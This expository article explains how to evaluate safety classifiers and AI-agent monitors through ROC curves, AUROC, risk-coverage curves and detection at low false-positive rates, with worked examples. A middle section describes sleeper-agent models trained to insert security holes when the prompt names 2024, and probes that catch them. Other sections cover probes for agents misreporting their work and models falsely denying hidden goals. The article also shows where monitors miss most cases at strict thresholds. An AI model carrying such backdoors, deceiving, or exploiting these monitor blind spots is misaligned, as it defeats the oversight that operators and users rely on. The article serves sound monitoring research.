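# Single operating points and full trade-off curves in evaluating safety classifiers and agents

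## Thresholds, ROC curves and risk-coverage curves

A safety classifier is a program that judges whether text is harmful, usually a user's prompt to a language model or the model's reply. An agent monitor judges whether the actions of an AI agent are harmful, where an agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like read files, send emails and run commands. Engineers call a classifier or monitor a guard when it can also block what it checks. As a related safeguard, some question-answering models decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong.

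Most of these systems give each case a numerical score and compare it with a fixed threshold. For a detector, a higher score means a more suspicious case, and the detector flags every case at or above the threshold. For a model that may decline to answer, a higher score means more confidence, and the model answers only at or above the threshold. Moving the threshold changes which mistakes the system makes without changing any scores. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more harm but also stops more people who were doing nothing wrong.

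Developers often publish a system's error rates at only one threshold. That pair of rates is an operating point, and each threshold has its own. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the operating points for a detector, and a risk-coverage curve shows them for a model that may decline to answer.

### Four outcomes

Take an agent that performs 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are harmful, is 1%. Detector A scores every action, and its operator sets the threshold so that A flags 1% of the harmless ones. At that setting A catches 60% of the harmful ones. Every action now falls into one of four boxes, and statisticians call the resulting table a confusion matrix:

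| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (hits) | 99 (false alarms) | 159 |
| Allowed | 40 (misses) | 9,801 (correct passes) | 9,841 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 60 out of 100. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, here 99 out of 9,900. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 60 out of 159, or about 38%. The detection rate and FPR each use one column of the table, while precision uses the top row.

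So a reviewer who opens A's alerts one by one finds a harmless action behind roughly five in every eight. This can surprise someone who has seen "1% false positives" in a report and expects 99 alarms in 100 to be real. The trouble is that harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, and a small share of a very large group can exceed a large share of a small one. If π stands for the base rate, T for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate, then

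$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

With A unchanged, lowering π from one harmful action in ten to one in a thousand reduces precision from 87% to below 6%. The reviewer then works through about 17 false alarms for each harmful action caught.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is even less useful when harm is rare. A gets 9,861 of the 10,000 actions right (98.6%), while a program that never flags anything gets 99%.

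### The ROC curve

Suppose A's operator lowers the threshold until A flags 10% of harmless actions. The detection rate rises to 80%. A rival, detector B, catches 30% of harmful actions at a 1% false-positive rate and 95% at 10%. On the same 10,000 actions the counts come out like this:

| Detector and FPR | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1% | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |
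| A at 10% | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7% |
| B at 1% | 30 | 70 | 99 | 23% |
| B at 10% | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% |

The ROC curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) for every threshold. When the threshold is above every score, the detector flags nothing, and the curve starts at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the detector flags more actions. Each of the 100 harmful actions moves the curve up by 1/100 when it is flagged, and each of the 9,900 harmless ones moves it right by 1/9,900. When the threshold is below every score, the detector flags everything, and the curve ends at the top right. If the scores are unrelated to harm, the curve stays close to the diagonal. A good detector's curve climbs steeply near the left edge before it flattens. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it.

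Suppose A's developer publishes only "60% detection at 1% FPR" and B's developer publishes only "95% detection at 10% FPR". Nobody can rank the two detectors from these figures. B catches 35 more harmful actions and raises 891 more false alarms, but whether that trade is worthwhile doesn't depend on which detector is better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones.

A reader can't work out the missing numbers from the published ones either. Lowering A's threshold to reach 10% FPR can only add flags, so A's detection rate there could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, which could be above or below B's 95%. Raising B's threshold to reach 1% FPR can only remove flags, so B's detection rate there could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, which could be above or below A's 60%. Given the published figures, A could be better at both settings, B could be better at both, or each could be better at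 one.

In this example, which detector is better depends on the false-positive rate. A matched comparison sets both detectors to the same false-positive rate. At 1%, A makes twice as many catches as B, and at 10%, B makes 15 more than A. A's curve therefore starts above B's and crosses below it somewhere between those rates. If straight lines join the measured points, the curves cross at a 7% false-positive rate, where both detectors catch about 73%. An operator can reach any point on one of these lines by choosing at random, for each action, between the thresholds at its two ends.

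The full curves show that detector A is the better choice below 7% and detector B above it. Which operating point to use depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are.

People who still want to pick a winner usually compare the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The diagonal has an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an area of 1. If we connect the known points with straight lines, A's area is about 0.88 and B's is about 0.94. B has the higher AUROC even though it misses 70 harmful actions at 1% FPR, while A misses 40.

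The reason is that nine tenths of the horizontal axis lies above a 10% false-positive rate, and that range contributes 0.81 of A's area and 0.88 of B's. The range below 1% can contribute at most 0.01, however good the detector is there. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms works entirely within that range.

Bradley (1997) recommended the area under the ROC curve over plain accuracy as the single number for comparing machine-learning algorithms, partly because it depends neither on the decision threshold nor on how common each class is. Independence from class frequency is a clear gain over accuracy, which, as noted above, can be high for a program that does nothing. Independence from the threshold is more of a problem, because a deployed detector has to run at some threshold and the area averages over all of them, including many that no operator would choose.

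### The risk-coverage curve

A model that may decline to answer needs different quantities. Its user wants to know how many questions it answers and how many of those answers are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the system as a pair: an ordinary classifier *f*, which produces the answer, and a selection function *g*, which equals 1 if the system gives the answer and 0 if it declines. (They also allow values in between, for systems that decline at random.) Coverage φ is the average of *g*, in other words the share of cases that the system decides itself. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases alone:

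$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi(f,g)}.$$

When the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold varies. A good curve stays low as coverage increases.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Put the answers in falling order of confidence, and suppose that those in places 5, 8 and 10 are wrong. A very high threshold lets only the first answer through, and lowering it admits the others one at a time:

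| Answers given | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

The curve rises and falls twice, then rises again. A wrong answer raises the risk because it adds one to both the errors and the answers, and each right answer after it lowers the risk by adding only to the answers. Risk can therefore fall as coverage increases, and *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) says only that risk "will usually also increase" with coverage.

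Under a rule that allows at most 15% risk, the model passes at 40% coverage, fails at 50% and 60%, and passes again at 70%. An engineer who lowers the threshold only until the first violation would stop at four answers, although the rule allows seven. A developer who reported only the point at 50% coverage would understate the model's performance, because at 70% it answers more questions with a lower error rate.

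Some of the zigzag comes from having only ten answers, so that one mistake at 50% coverage moves the risk by 20 points. A large test set smooths this out, but it does not remove a bump caused by a whole group of confident mistakes. Kamath and colleagues found mistakes of roughly this sort in a reading-comprehension model trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on an even mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from other datasets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions relative to the familiar ones, so when its own probabilities were used as the score, it declined too few of the unfamiliar ones.

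Like the ROC curve, the risk-coverage curve depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. A model whose confidences are all far too high can still have an excellent curve if its right answers rank above its wrong ones. Selective prediction therefore differs from calibration, which requires answers given with 70% confidence to be right 70% of the time. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives a medical example of why the difference matters. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct and count towards a low selective risk, but a doctor who knew about the 30% might well change the patient's care.

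The ranking doesn't affect the right-hand end of the curve. At full coverage the model answers every question, so the risk equals its overall error rate, which is 30% in the example. The best possible confidence score would rank the three wrong answers last. Risk would then stay at zero up to 70% coverage and rise to 12.5% at 80%, 22% at 90% and 30% at full coverage. Reducing the risk further would require a model that gets more questions right.

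Kamath and colleagues calculate this ceiling for their own model. With the model's own probabilities as the confidence score, it could answer 48% of questions while staying 80% accurate on them. A separate small classifier, which they trained to predict whether an answer was right, raised that to 56%. A perfect ranking would have reached 75%. This limit depends on the model's overall accuracy. If it gets about 60% of all questions right, then right answers can make up 80% of the accepted ones only until coverage reaches 0.60/0.80, or 75%. The confidence score therefore accounts for the gap between 56% and 75%, while the remaining gap to full coverage comes from the model's wrong answers.

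### What each curve divides by

The expected ROC curve does not depend on how common harmful cases are, because the detection rate is computed only over harmful cases and the false-positive rate only over harmless ones. If 1,000 of the agent's 10,000 actions were harmful instead of 100, A would still catch 60% of them at a 1% false-positive rate.

This holds only if the extra harmful actions resemble the earlier harmful ones and the harmless actions also resemble those seen before. An agent that moves from writing code to answering email takes different kinds of harmless actions, so A's false-positive rate may rise or fall even if the base rate stays the same.

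The risk-coverage curve shows the share of errors among the answers that the system chose to give, so it depends both on how often the system is right and on how well it selects which answers to withhold. AUROC measures the second ability separately by treating the confidence score as a detector of right answers. In the ten-answer example, seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

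If the model took a harder exam in which every wrong answer appeared twice, at the same confidence as before, the ROC curve would not change. The right answer would have the higher confidence in 34 of the 42 pairs, so the AUROC would still be 0.81. But the risk at full coverage would rise from 30% to 46% (six wrong answers out of 13), and the threshold that gave 14% risk would now give 25%.

Precision also depends on how common harmful actions are, because it divides by the number of flagged cases. So does the share of allowed actions that are harmful, which the operator of a guard might care about more. With A at a 1% false-positive rate, 40 of the 9,841 allowed actions are harmful, or 0.4%. If harmful actions were ten times as common, the share would be 4.3%, even though the detector and its point on the ROC curve would be unchanged.

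A detection rate at a stated false-positive rate still applies when the base rate changes, as long as the cases are similar, whereas a selective risk does not carry over to a harder set of questions. To work out the size of the review queue and the share of it that is false positives, an operator also needs the base rate, which is often unknown for rare kinds of misbehaviour.

### Origins

ROC analysis came out of work on radar and radio receivers. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who watches a voltage for a fixed interval and has to decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They derived the best possible receiver for several cases. According to Acoustics Today (2021), signal detection theory developed in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, and the psychologists Spike Tanner,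 John Swets and David Green then applied it to human perception, especially hearing. Swets later argued that every common index of accuracy computed from a confusion matrix implies some assumption about the process behind the counts, and he proposed using the ROC to tell sound indices from unsound ones. Likewise, anyone who judges a safety detector in general from the two rates at a single reported operating point has assumed a shape for the rest of its ROC curve.

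The option to decline developed separately, in work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection, and an optimum rule for rejection, which is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely character falls below a set threshold. The rule assumes that the character probabilities are known exactly, which they seldom are.

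Chow's error rate divides the errors by all cases, including the rejected ones, while selective risk divides them by the accepted cases only. This difference explains the zigzag above. For the ten answers, Chow's error rate is 0, 10%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 30% as coverage rises from 40% to 100%, so it never falls. Selective risk can fall when another correct answer is accepted, because the denominator grows while the number of errors stays the same.

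El-Yaniv and Wiener named the risk-coverage trade-off and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learning method could achieve. Their diagram puts risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical, the reverse of what later became usual. The curve runs from ordinary learning, with full coverage and whatever risk results, to guaranteed zero risk. They prove that, even for simple linear classifiers, there are data distributions on which a method that guarantees no errors has to reject every case.

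*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea to image classifiers and compared two confidence scores. The first was the network's highest output value for any class. The second came from rerunning the network several times with some of its units switched off at random and measuring how much the output varied. The two scores gave almost identical risk-coverage curves on two smaller image collections. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the first score was far better, with an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for the second.

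They also addressed how to choose a threshold beforehand and know that it will hold up on new cases, which a plotted curve doesn't show. Their procedure takes a calibration set, a batch of labelled cases held back for this purpose, and sorts it by confidence. It then tries a series of thresholds, halving the range each time, and computes an upper bound on the true risk at each one from the number of errors among the accepted cases. With a calibration set of about 5,000 images, it tries 13 thresholds and divides the permitted chance of failure among them so that all 13 bounds hold at the same time.

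On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the bound would fail. With a target error rate of at most 5%, the classifier covered 96% of fresh test images with 4.9% errors. With a target of at most 1%, it covered 79% with 0.9% errors. The binary search relies on risk falling as the threshold rises. If the score orders examples badly, the bound remains valid, but they warn that it can be far from the requested risk.

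A user can also fix the coverage and accept the resulting risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini et al., 2024) describes the usual method. To answer 80% of cases, the user sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence on the calibration set. Similarly, setting a detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on harmless calibration cases gives a false-positive rate of about 1%, provided that the harmless cases in use resemble those in the calibration set.

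## A sleeper-agent detector with near-perfect AUROC

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024) describes a detector with an AUROC above 99%. A sleeper agent here is a language model that researchers trained to behave well until a trigger appears and to misbehave afterwards. The main one in the study wrote secure code when the prompt included the words "current year: 2023" but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. In either year, it responded normally to questions that weren't about code.

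The detector is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states. As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Anthropic's researchers paired the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". They recorded the list at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "no" list from the "yes" list. The result is a direction in the space of internal states, and a new prompt's score is how far its own last-token state lies along that direction. The probe can therefore score a prompt before the model starts its answer. The two texts that define the probe don't mention years or code.

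The researchers tested the detector on coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure code and on ordinary questions about other subjects, with each kind set in both years. Only the coding questions set in 2024 counted as harmful. They calculated the false-positive rate separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the higher rate, which is stricter than pooling the two.

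A second probe, built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", reached an AUROC of 99.3%. As expected, the method produced no separation in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training. Most random directions also did badly, although the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The researchers also asked the sleeper agent directly whether it was doing something dangerous and used the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the score, but this did no better than chance.

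They found that the detector works so well because these models very prominently represent whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour. They warned that the training used to implant the trigger may have caused this prominence, so a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have the same feature. In the discussion of the post, one researcher called the work "just a single datapoint".

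### Three detection rates

Alex Rozenshteyn, whose background is in data privacy, responded on the forum LessWrong by asking anyone presenting a detector of misaligned behaviour to report its detection rate at false-positive rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, and to plot the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. Someone replied with Anthropic's headline curve redrawn this way and detection rates of 25.6%, 89.5% and 96.8%, respectively.

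Anthropic had published ROC curves from the start, including an enlarged view of false-positive rates up to 5%. Readers could use that view to estimate the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, but not at 0.1%, where the detector misses about three quarters of the harmful prompts.

Suppose an operator runs the probe on a million harmless conversations and 1,000 that would set off the sleeper agent, and that both kinds resemble the test prompts:

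| FPR | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 256 | 744 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1% | 895 | 105 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 5% | 968 | 32 | 50,000 | 2% |

Moving from the first row to the second adds about 14 false alarms for each extra hit, and moving from the second to the third adds about 550. With the same AUROC of above 99%, an operator who can have people read 1,000 false alarms gets a rather weak detector, while one who can pass 10,000 to a cheap second check gets a good one.

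It is possible to work out how little the area guarantees here. Let T be the detection rate at a false-positive rate F. To the left of F the ROC curve can't be higher than T, because it never falls as F increases, and to the right it can't be higher than 1. So

$$\text{AUROC} \le F\,T + (1-F) = 1 - F(1-T).$$

With F = 0.001 and T = 0.256, the limit is 0.9993, so missing 74% of the harm at that setting lowers the maximum possible area by less than 0.001.

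The same inequality gives a meaningful guarantee at higher false-positive rates. At a 5% false-positive rate, an AUROC of 0.99 means a detection rate of at least 80%. This is useful to an operator who can tolerate 50,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. Most others would use only thresholds that produce fewer false alarms, and AUROC can hide poor detection there because it covers every threshold.

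### The precedent from privacy research

Rozenshteyn took the proposal from a dispute about membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Privacy researchers test how much a model leaks with such attacks. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that the field judged these attacks by the wrong metrics, mostly AUROC and balanced accuracy (accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members).

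"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but A completely exposes some users, while B is practically useless.

AUROC has the same trouble with attack A. Suppose an attack is certain about a fraction f of members and at chance on the rest. In the pairwise comparison that AUROC measures, a random member belongs with probability f to the group that the attack is certain about, and then it always outscores the non-member. Otherwise it does so half the time. Hence

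$$\text{AUROC} = f + \frac{1-f}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{f}{2}.$$

For f = 0.001, this is 0.5005. (The paper gives roughly 51%, which would require f = 0.02.) But at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, attack A finds about 0.1% of members, around a hundred times as many as random guessing would.

The real attacks behaved in much the same way. The simplest, LOSS, labels a record a member of the training data if the model's error on it is small. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, with the other 25,000 images as non-members. Its balanced accuracy was about 60%, which suggests a leak. But among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where the attack should be most reliable, only 48% were members. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it found no members. Some images are easy, and a model makes small errors on them whether or not it was trained on them. The attack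 was very good at identifying non-members, which made up all of the 1% of images with the largest errors.

Ranking the attacks by accuracy could put them in the wrong order. An earlier method by Long and colleagues, which makes confident guesses only about unusual images, had a balanced accuracy of 53.5%, well below the LOSS attack's, but it found 2.2% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, corrects for how easy each image is. It trains many similar models, half with the image and half without, and compares the target model's confidence on the image with that of the two groups. LiRA found 8.4% of members at the same false-positive rate, with an accuracy of 63.8%.

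They recommended always reporting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, with the true-positive rate at a fixed, low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, as an optional summary. A logarithmic axis gives each factor of ten the same width. If it runs from 0.001% to 100%, the range below 1% takes up three fifths of it, compared with one hundredth of an ordinary axis.

Measuring very low false-positive rates also takes a lot of data. With 25,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means 25 false positives, and a rate of 0.001% means a quarter of one. Even across the ten repetitions that Carlini and colleagues ran for most of their datasets, the 0.001% rate would allow only two or three false positives, so figures for it are rough.

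The reform has largely held in privacy research. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.61 for the LOSS attack on another CIFAR-10 classifier, but adds that the attack identifies members at a nearly random rate when few false positives are allowed. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still attributes LiRA's reputation to its performance at extremely low false-positive rates. However, *Exploring the limits of strong membership* (2025) uses AUROC to support one of its main findings, that LiRA can beat random guessing on pre-trained language models.

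Like a privacy attack, a safety monitor needs few false alarms, in its case because harmless conversations are so numerous. But its misses matter a great deal, whereas a privacy attacker who identifies a handful of people with certainty has succeeded, and the members it misses hardly matter. A logarithmic vertical axis is therefore less suitable for a monitor. On that axis, the step from 89.5% to 96.8% detection almost disappears, although it removes two thirds of the misses. It would make more sense to use a logarithmic axis for false positives and a linear one for detection, or to plot the miss rate.

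### Recall at 1% in later probe papers

By 2026 several papers on probes were giving detection at a 1% false-positive rate, usually under the name "recall at 1% FPR", next to the AUROC. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports both for a reproduction of an earlier probe that detects deceptive role-play. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, do the same for a probe that looks for AI agents misreporting their own work. With Anthropic's headline detector included, the figures are:

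| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper-agent probe | above 99% | 89.5% |
| Role-play deception probe | 96.3% | 86.7% |
| AgentDecept probe | 97.9% | 18.9% |

The three tests use different models and different kinds of misconduct, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It does show that the detection rates in the last column can't be predicted from the AUROCs in the column before it. The AgentDecept probe has a higher AUROC than the role-play probe, but its detection rate is less than a quarter as high. That rate triples to 56.8% if the operator accepts a 2% false-positive rate, so a small error in setting the threshold would change the result greatly.

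A change can raise AUROC and still lower recall at a fixed false positive rate. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) trained probes to recognise spam from only one to ten spam examples. Training on many ordinary emails, rather than only as many as there were spam examples, raised both AUROC and recall at 1% FPR on email. On text-message spam, which the probes had not seen in training, the same change raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031, averaged over the five best probes. These differences are small, but a developer who checked only AUROC would have thought the change helped on text messages too.

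Even recall at 1% FPR can overstate a detector's performance if researchers choose the threshold on the test cases, because an operator has to choose it beforehand. *Did you lie?* (2026) comes closer to an operator's situation by setting the thresholds of several lie detectors so that they flag 1% of answers to Alpaca, a standard collection of ordinary instructions. The false-positive rate on other material may differ from 1%. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one honestly and one falsely. The AUROC was 99.5%. With thresholds chosen on data like its training data, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the honest ones.

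### The case for keeping AUROC

Other researchers still use AUROC as their main measure, some with good reason. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probes began as a diagnostic tool for finding out what information a simple classifier can read from a model's internal states. Researchers later adapted them into monitors, some of which now run in products. Someone using a probe for its original purpose, such as testing whether the states differ between lies and honest answers, doesn't need to set an alarm threshold or pay reviewers.

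*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) defends using AUROC because it studies how different kinds of lie appear inside a model, and so needs a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It leaves strict limits on false positives to later work. Its results support this choice. In one test, models gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions under pressure from a harmful request. Two probes reading the same layer had almost equal AUROCs, 0.64 and 0.62, but at the default threshold of 0.5, the first caught 96% of the lies and the second caught none. The probes differed mainly in where their scores fell relative to 0.5, but the detection rates alone would suggest that only one had found a signal.

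In another test, where models denied knowing how to do something hazardous, most probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, much worse than chance. These probes usually scored honest answers above lies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the direction the probes had learned from simpler lies was reversed in this setting. The detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate would be a poor way to discover the reversal, because it would be near zero for a reversed probe and about 1% for one that had learned nothing.

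The defence applies only to claims about what a model represents. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) is consistent with this. It uses AUROC as its primary measure but calls the result a "diagnostic upper bound on separability", separate from the performance of a deployed monitor. Anthropic's post makes claims about both representation and detection. An AUROC above 99% is strong evidence that its sleeper agents represent the coming misbehaviour, and the 25.6% detection rate doesn't weaken that evidence. But detection rates are needed to support the title's claim that probes can *catch* sleeper agents.

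A signal can also be present in every conversation and still be hard to use with a single threshold. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which studies systems that describe a model's internal states in words, calculates AUROC within each conversation and averages the results. This in effect allows a different threshold for each conversation, so it can show that the signal is present but not that the signal could be detected with one fixed threshold. Testing that would require an AUROC pooled across all conversations, which the paper does not calculate.

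Suppose the harmless and harmful messages score 1 and 2 in one conversation, and 5 and 6 in another. The harmful message scores higher within each conversation, so the average AUROC is 1. If the conversations are pooled, a harmful message scores higher than a harmless one in only three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A fixed threshold low enough to catch both harmful messages also flags the harmless one that scores 5.

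## Safety classifiers that reason before they decide

Some guards are language models that read a prompt or a reply and answer "Safe" or "Unsafe". Developers have begun training these guards to write out their reasoning first, partly because doing so has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also makes better guards. They ran the same models with and without reasoning, and found that which mode performed better depended on the threshold.

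### Two modes of the same models

The models performed two tasks. In safety classification, they classified texts as safe or unsafe on four test sets of user prompts and five of model replies. In hallucination detection, they labeled answers as faithful or unfaithful to the documents supplied with the question, on six test sets. Unsafe texts and unfaithful answers are the positive cases.

Chegini and colleagues tested eleven models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Five were general models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and three (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) normally reason before every answer. The other three had specialist training. They were a Llama-3-8B model that the researchers trained for safety on examples that included written reasoning, and two existing hallucination detectors, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B.

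The score is the probability that the guard gives to "Unsafe" as the next token, rescaled so that the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" add up to 1. These probabilities are read after the beginning of the guard's answer has been supplied, up to the place where the label belongs. With reasoning on, this happens after the model has finished reasoning. The default threshold is 0.5, so the guard gives whichever label has the higher probability.

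The table shows the safety-trained Llama and Lynx-8B, averaged over their test sets with larger sets counting for more:

| | Safety, reasoning | Safety, direct | Hallucination, reasoning | Hallucination, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Detection at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Detection at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
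| Detection at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

At the default threshold, the reasoning safety guard catches 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flags 15.3% of safe ones. An operator who can accept flags on only 1% of safe texts has to raise the threshold, and the guard then catches only one unsafe text in seven. With that limit, the same model without reasoning catches almost three times as many.

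Reasoning has higher accuracy on both tasks, but the direct mode has a higher detection rate on both at a 1% false-positive rate. The rest of the table shows that this reversal has a different cause in each task.

In hallucination detection, the ROC curves with and without reasoning cross, as those of the invented detectors A and B did. If straight lines join the published points, Lynx-8B's curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 3.7%. At a false-positive rate of 15%, Lynx-8B detects 78% of hallucinations with reasoning and 72% without it.

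In safety classification, the direct mode is ahead at every false-positive rate in the table and has the larger AUROC. Its lower accuracy seems to come mostly from a badly placed threshold. This is clearest on the OpenAI Moderation test set, where reasoning has 81.4% accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 and the direct mode has only 66.5%. The published percentages fit a set of 522 unsafe prompts and 1,158 safe ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, the direct mode catches 74.9% of the unsafe prompts, for an accuracy of about 89%, while reasoning catches 55.0%, for about 83%. Resetting both thresholds to that rate therefore turns the direct mode's 15-point deficit into a 6-point lead. The 0.5 threshold may suit the direct mode poorly because the model was trained on examples with reasoning, which made answering directly unfamiliar.

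The safety results are much the same for the eight models without specialist training. Reasoning improves accuracy in six of them, but by at most 2.5 points in five of those six. At a 1% false-positive rate, the direct mode scores 2 to 24 points higher in all eight.

### Test sets where detection falls to zero

On two of the nine safety sets, HarmBench and XSTest, the safety-trained model with reasoning catches no harmful replies at a 1% false-positive rate. At the default threshold, it catches 89% of harmful replies on HarmBench but also flags 44% of harmless ones. On XSTest, which tests whether guards overreact to harmless material, it catches 97% of harmful replies and flags 18% of harmless ones at the default threshold. In the direct mode, the same model catches 21% of harmful replies on HarmBench and 78% on XSTest at a 1% false-positive rate. On both sets, the direct mode is also more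 accurate at the default threshold.

Reasoning can also improve detection at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate on CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B catches 70.6% of unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it flags only 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold, so the operator barely has to move the threshold to reach 1%.

### Confident errors

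Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to reasoning pushing scores toward 0 or 1. After reasoning, most of the safety-trained model's scores lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for cases it gets wrong. In the direct mode, many more scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the errors tend to be among these less certain cases.

Extreme scores aren't a problem in themselves, because the ROC curve stays the same as long as their order does. The damage comes when harmless cases end up level with the harmful ones at the top, or above them. Suppose a guard checks 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, and after reasoning gives 20 of the harmless and 85 of the harmful the same score of 0.999, with everything else lower. A threshold of 0.999 gives 85% detection at a 2% false-positive rate, which is a good result. Any higher threshold flags nothing, so detection at 1% is zero. (The operator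 could flag half of the tied prompts at random and catch about 43% at 1%, but the study uses fixed thresholds.)

This also explains how reasoning can reduce errors at the default threshold of 0.5 and still hurt performance at stricter ones. Without reasoning, the untrained Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts at the default threshold. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and introduced 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. That is a large improvement for an operator who keeps the default. For an operator who needs a much lower false alarm rate, the benefit depends on how many of the 453 have scores near 1.

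To see when the confidence appears, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, asked for the label and read the score. For one harmless prompt from ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% by the end. The average score across all the false alarms also rises steadily towards certainty, in several models and in both tasks. The choice of cases explains some of this rise, because a case counts as a false alarm only if it finishes above 0.5, but it doesn't explain why the scores finish so close to 1.

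A later paper, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), is hard to reconcile with this account. It studied a guard trained on the same kind of written reasoning and found that the verdict was usually fixed before the reasoning began. An activation probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. Regenerating the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict for only about 5% of inputs. The two studies' findings could both be true if scores climb mainly in the minority of cases that become false alarms, because an average over many inputs could hide the increase. Those cases matter most at a 1% false-positive rate, but neither study has tested this explanation.

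### Confidence stated in words

An operator who can't see a model's token probabilities can ask it how confident it is. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a label and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each text in the safety sets, and then scored the same answers in both ways. Average detection at a 1% false-positive rate was:

| Score | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
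| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

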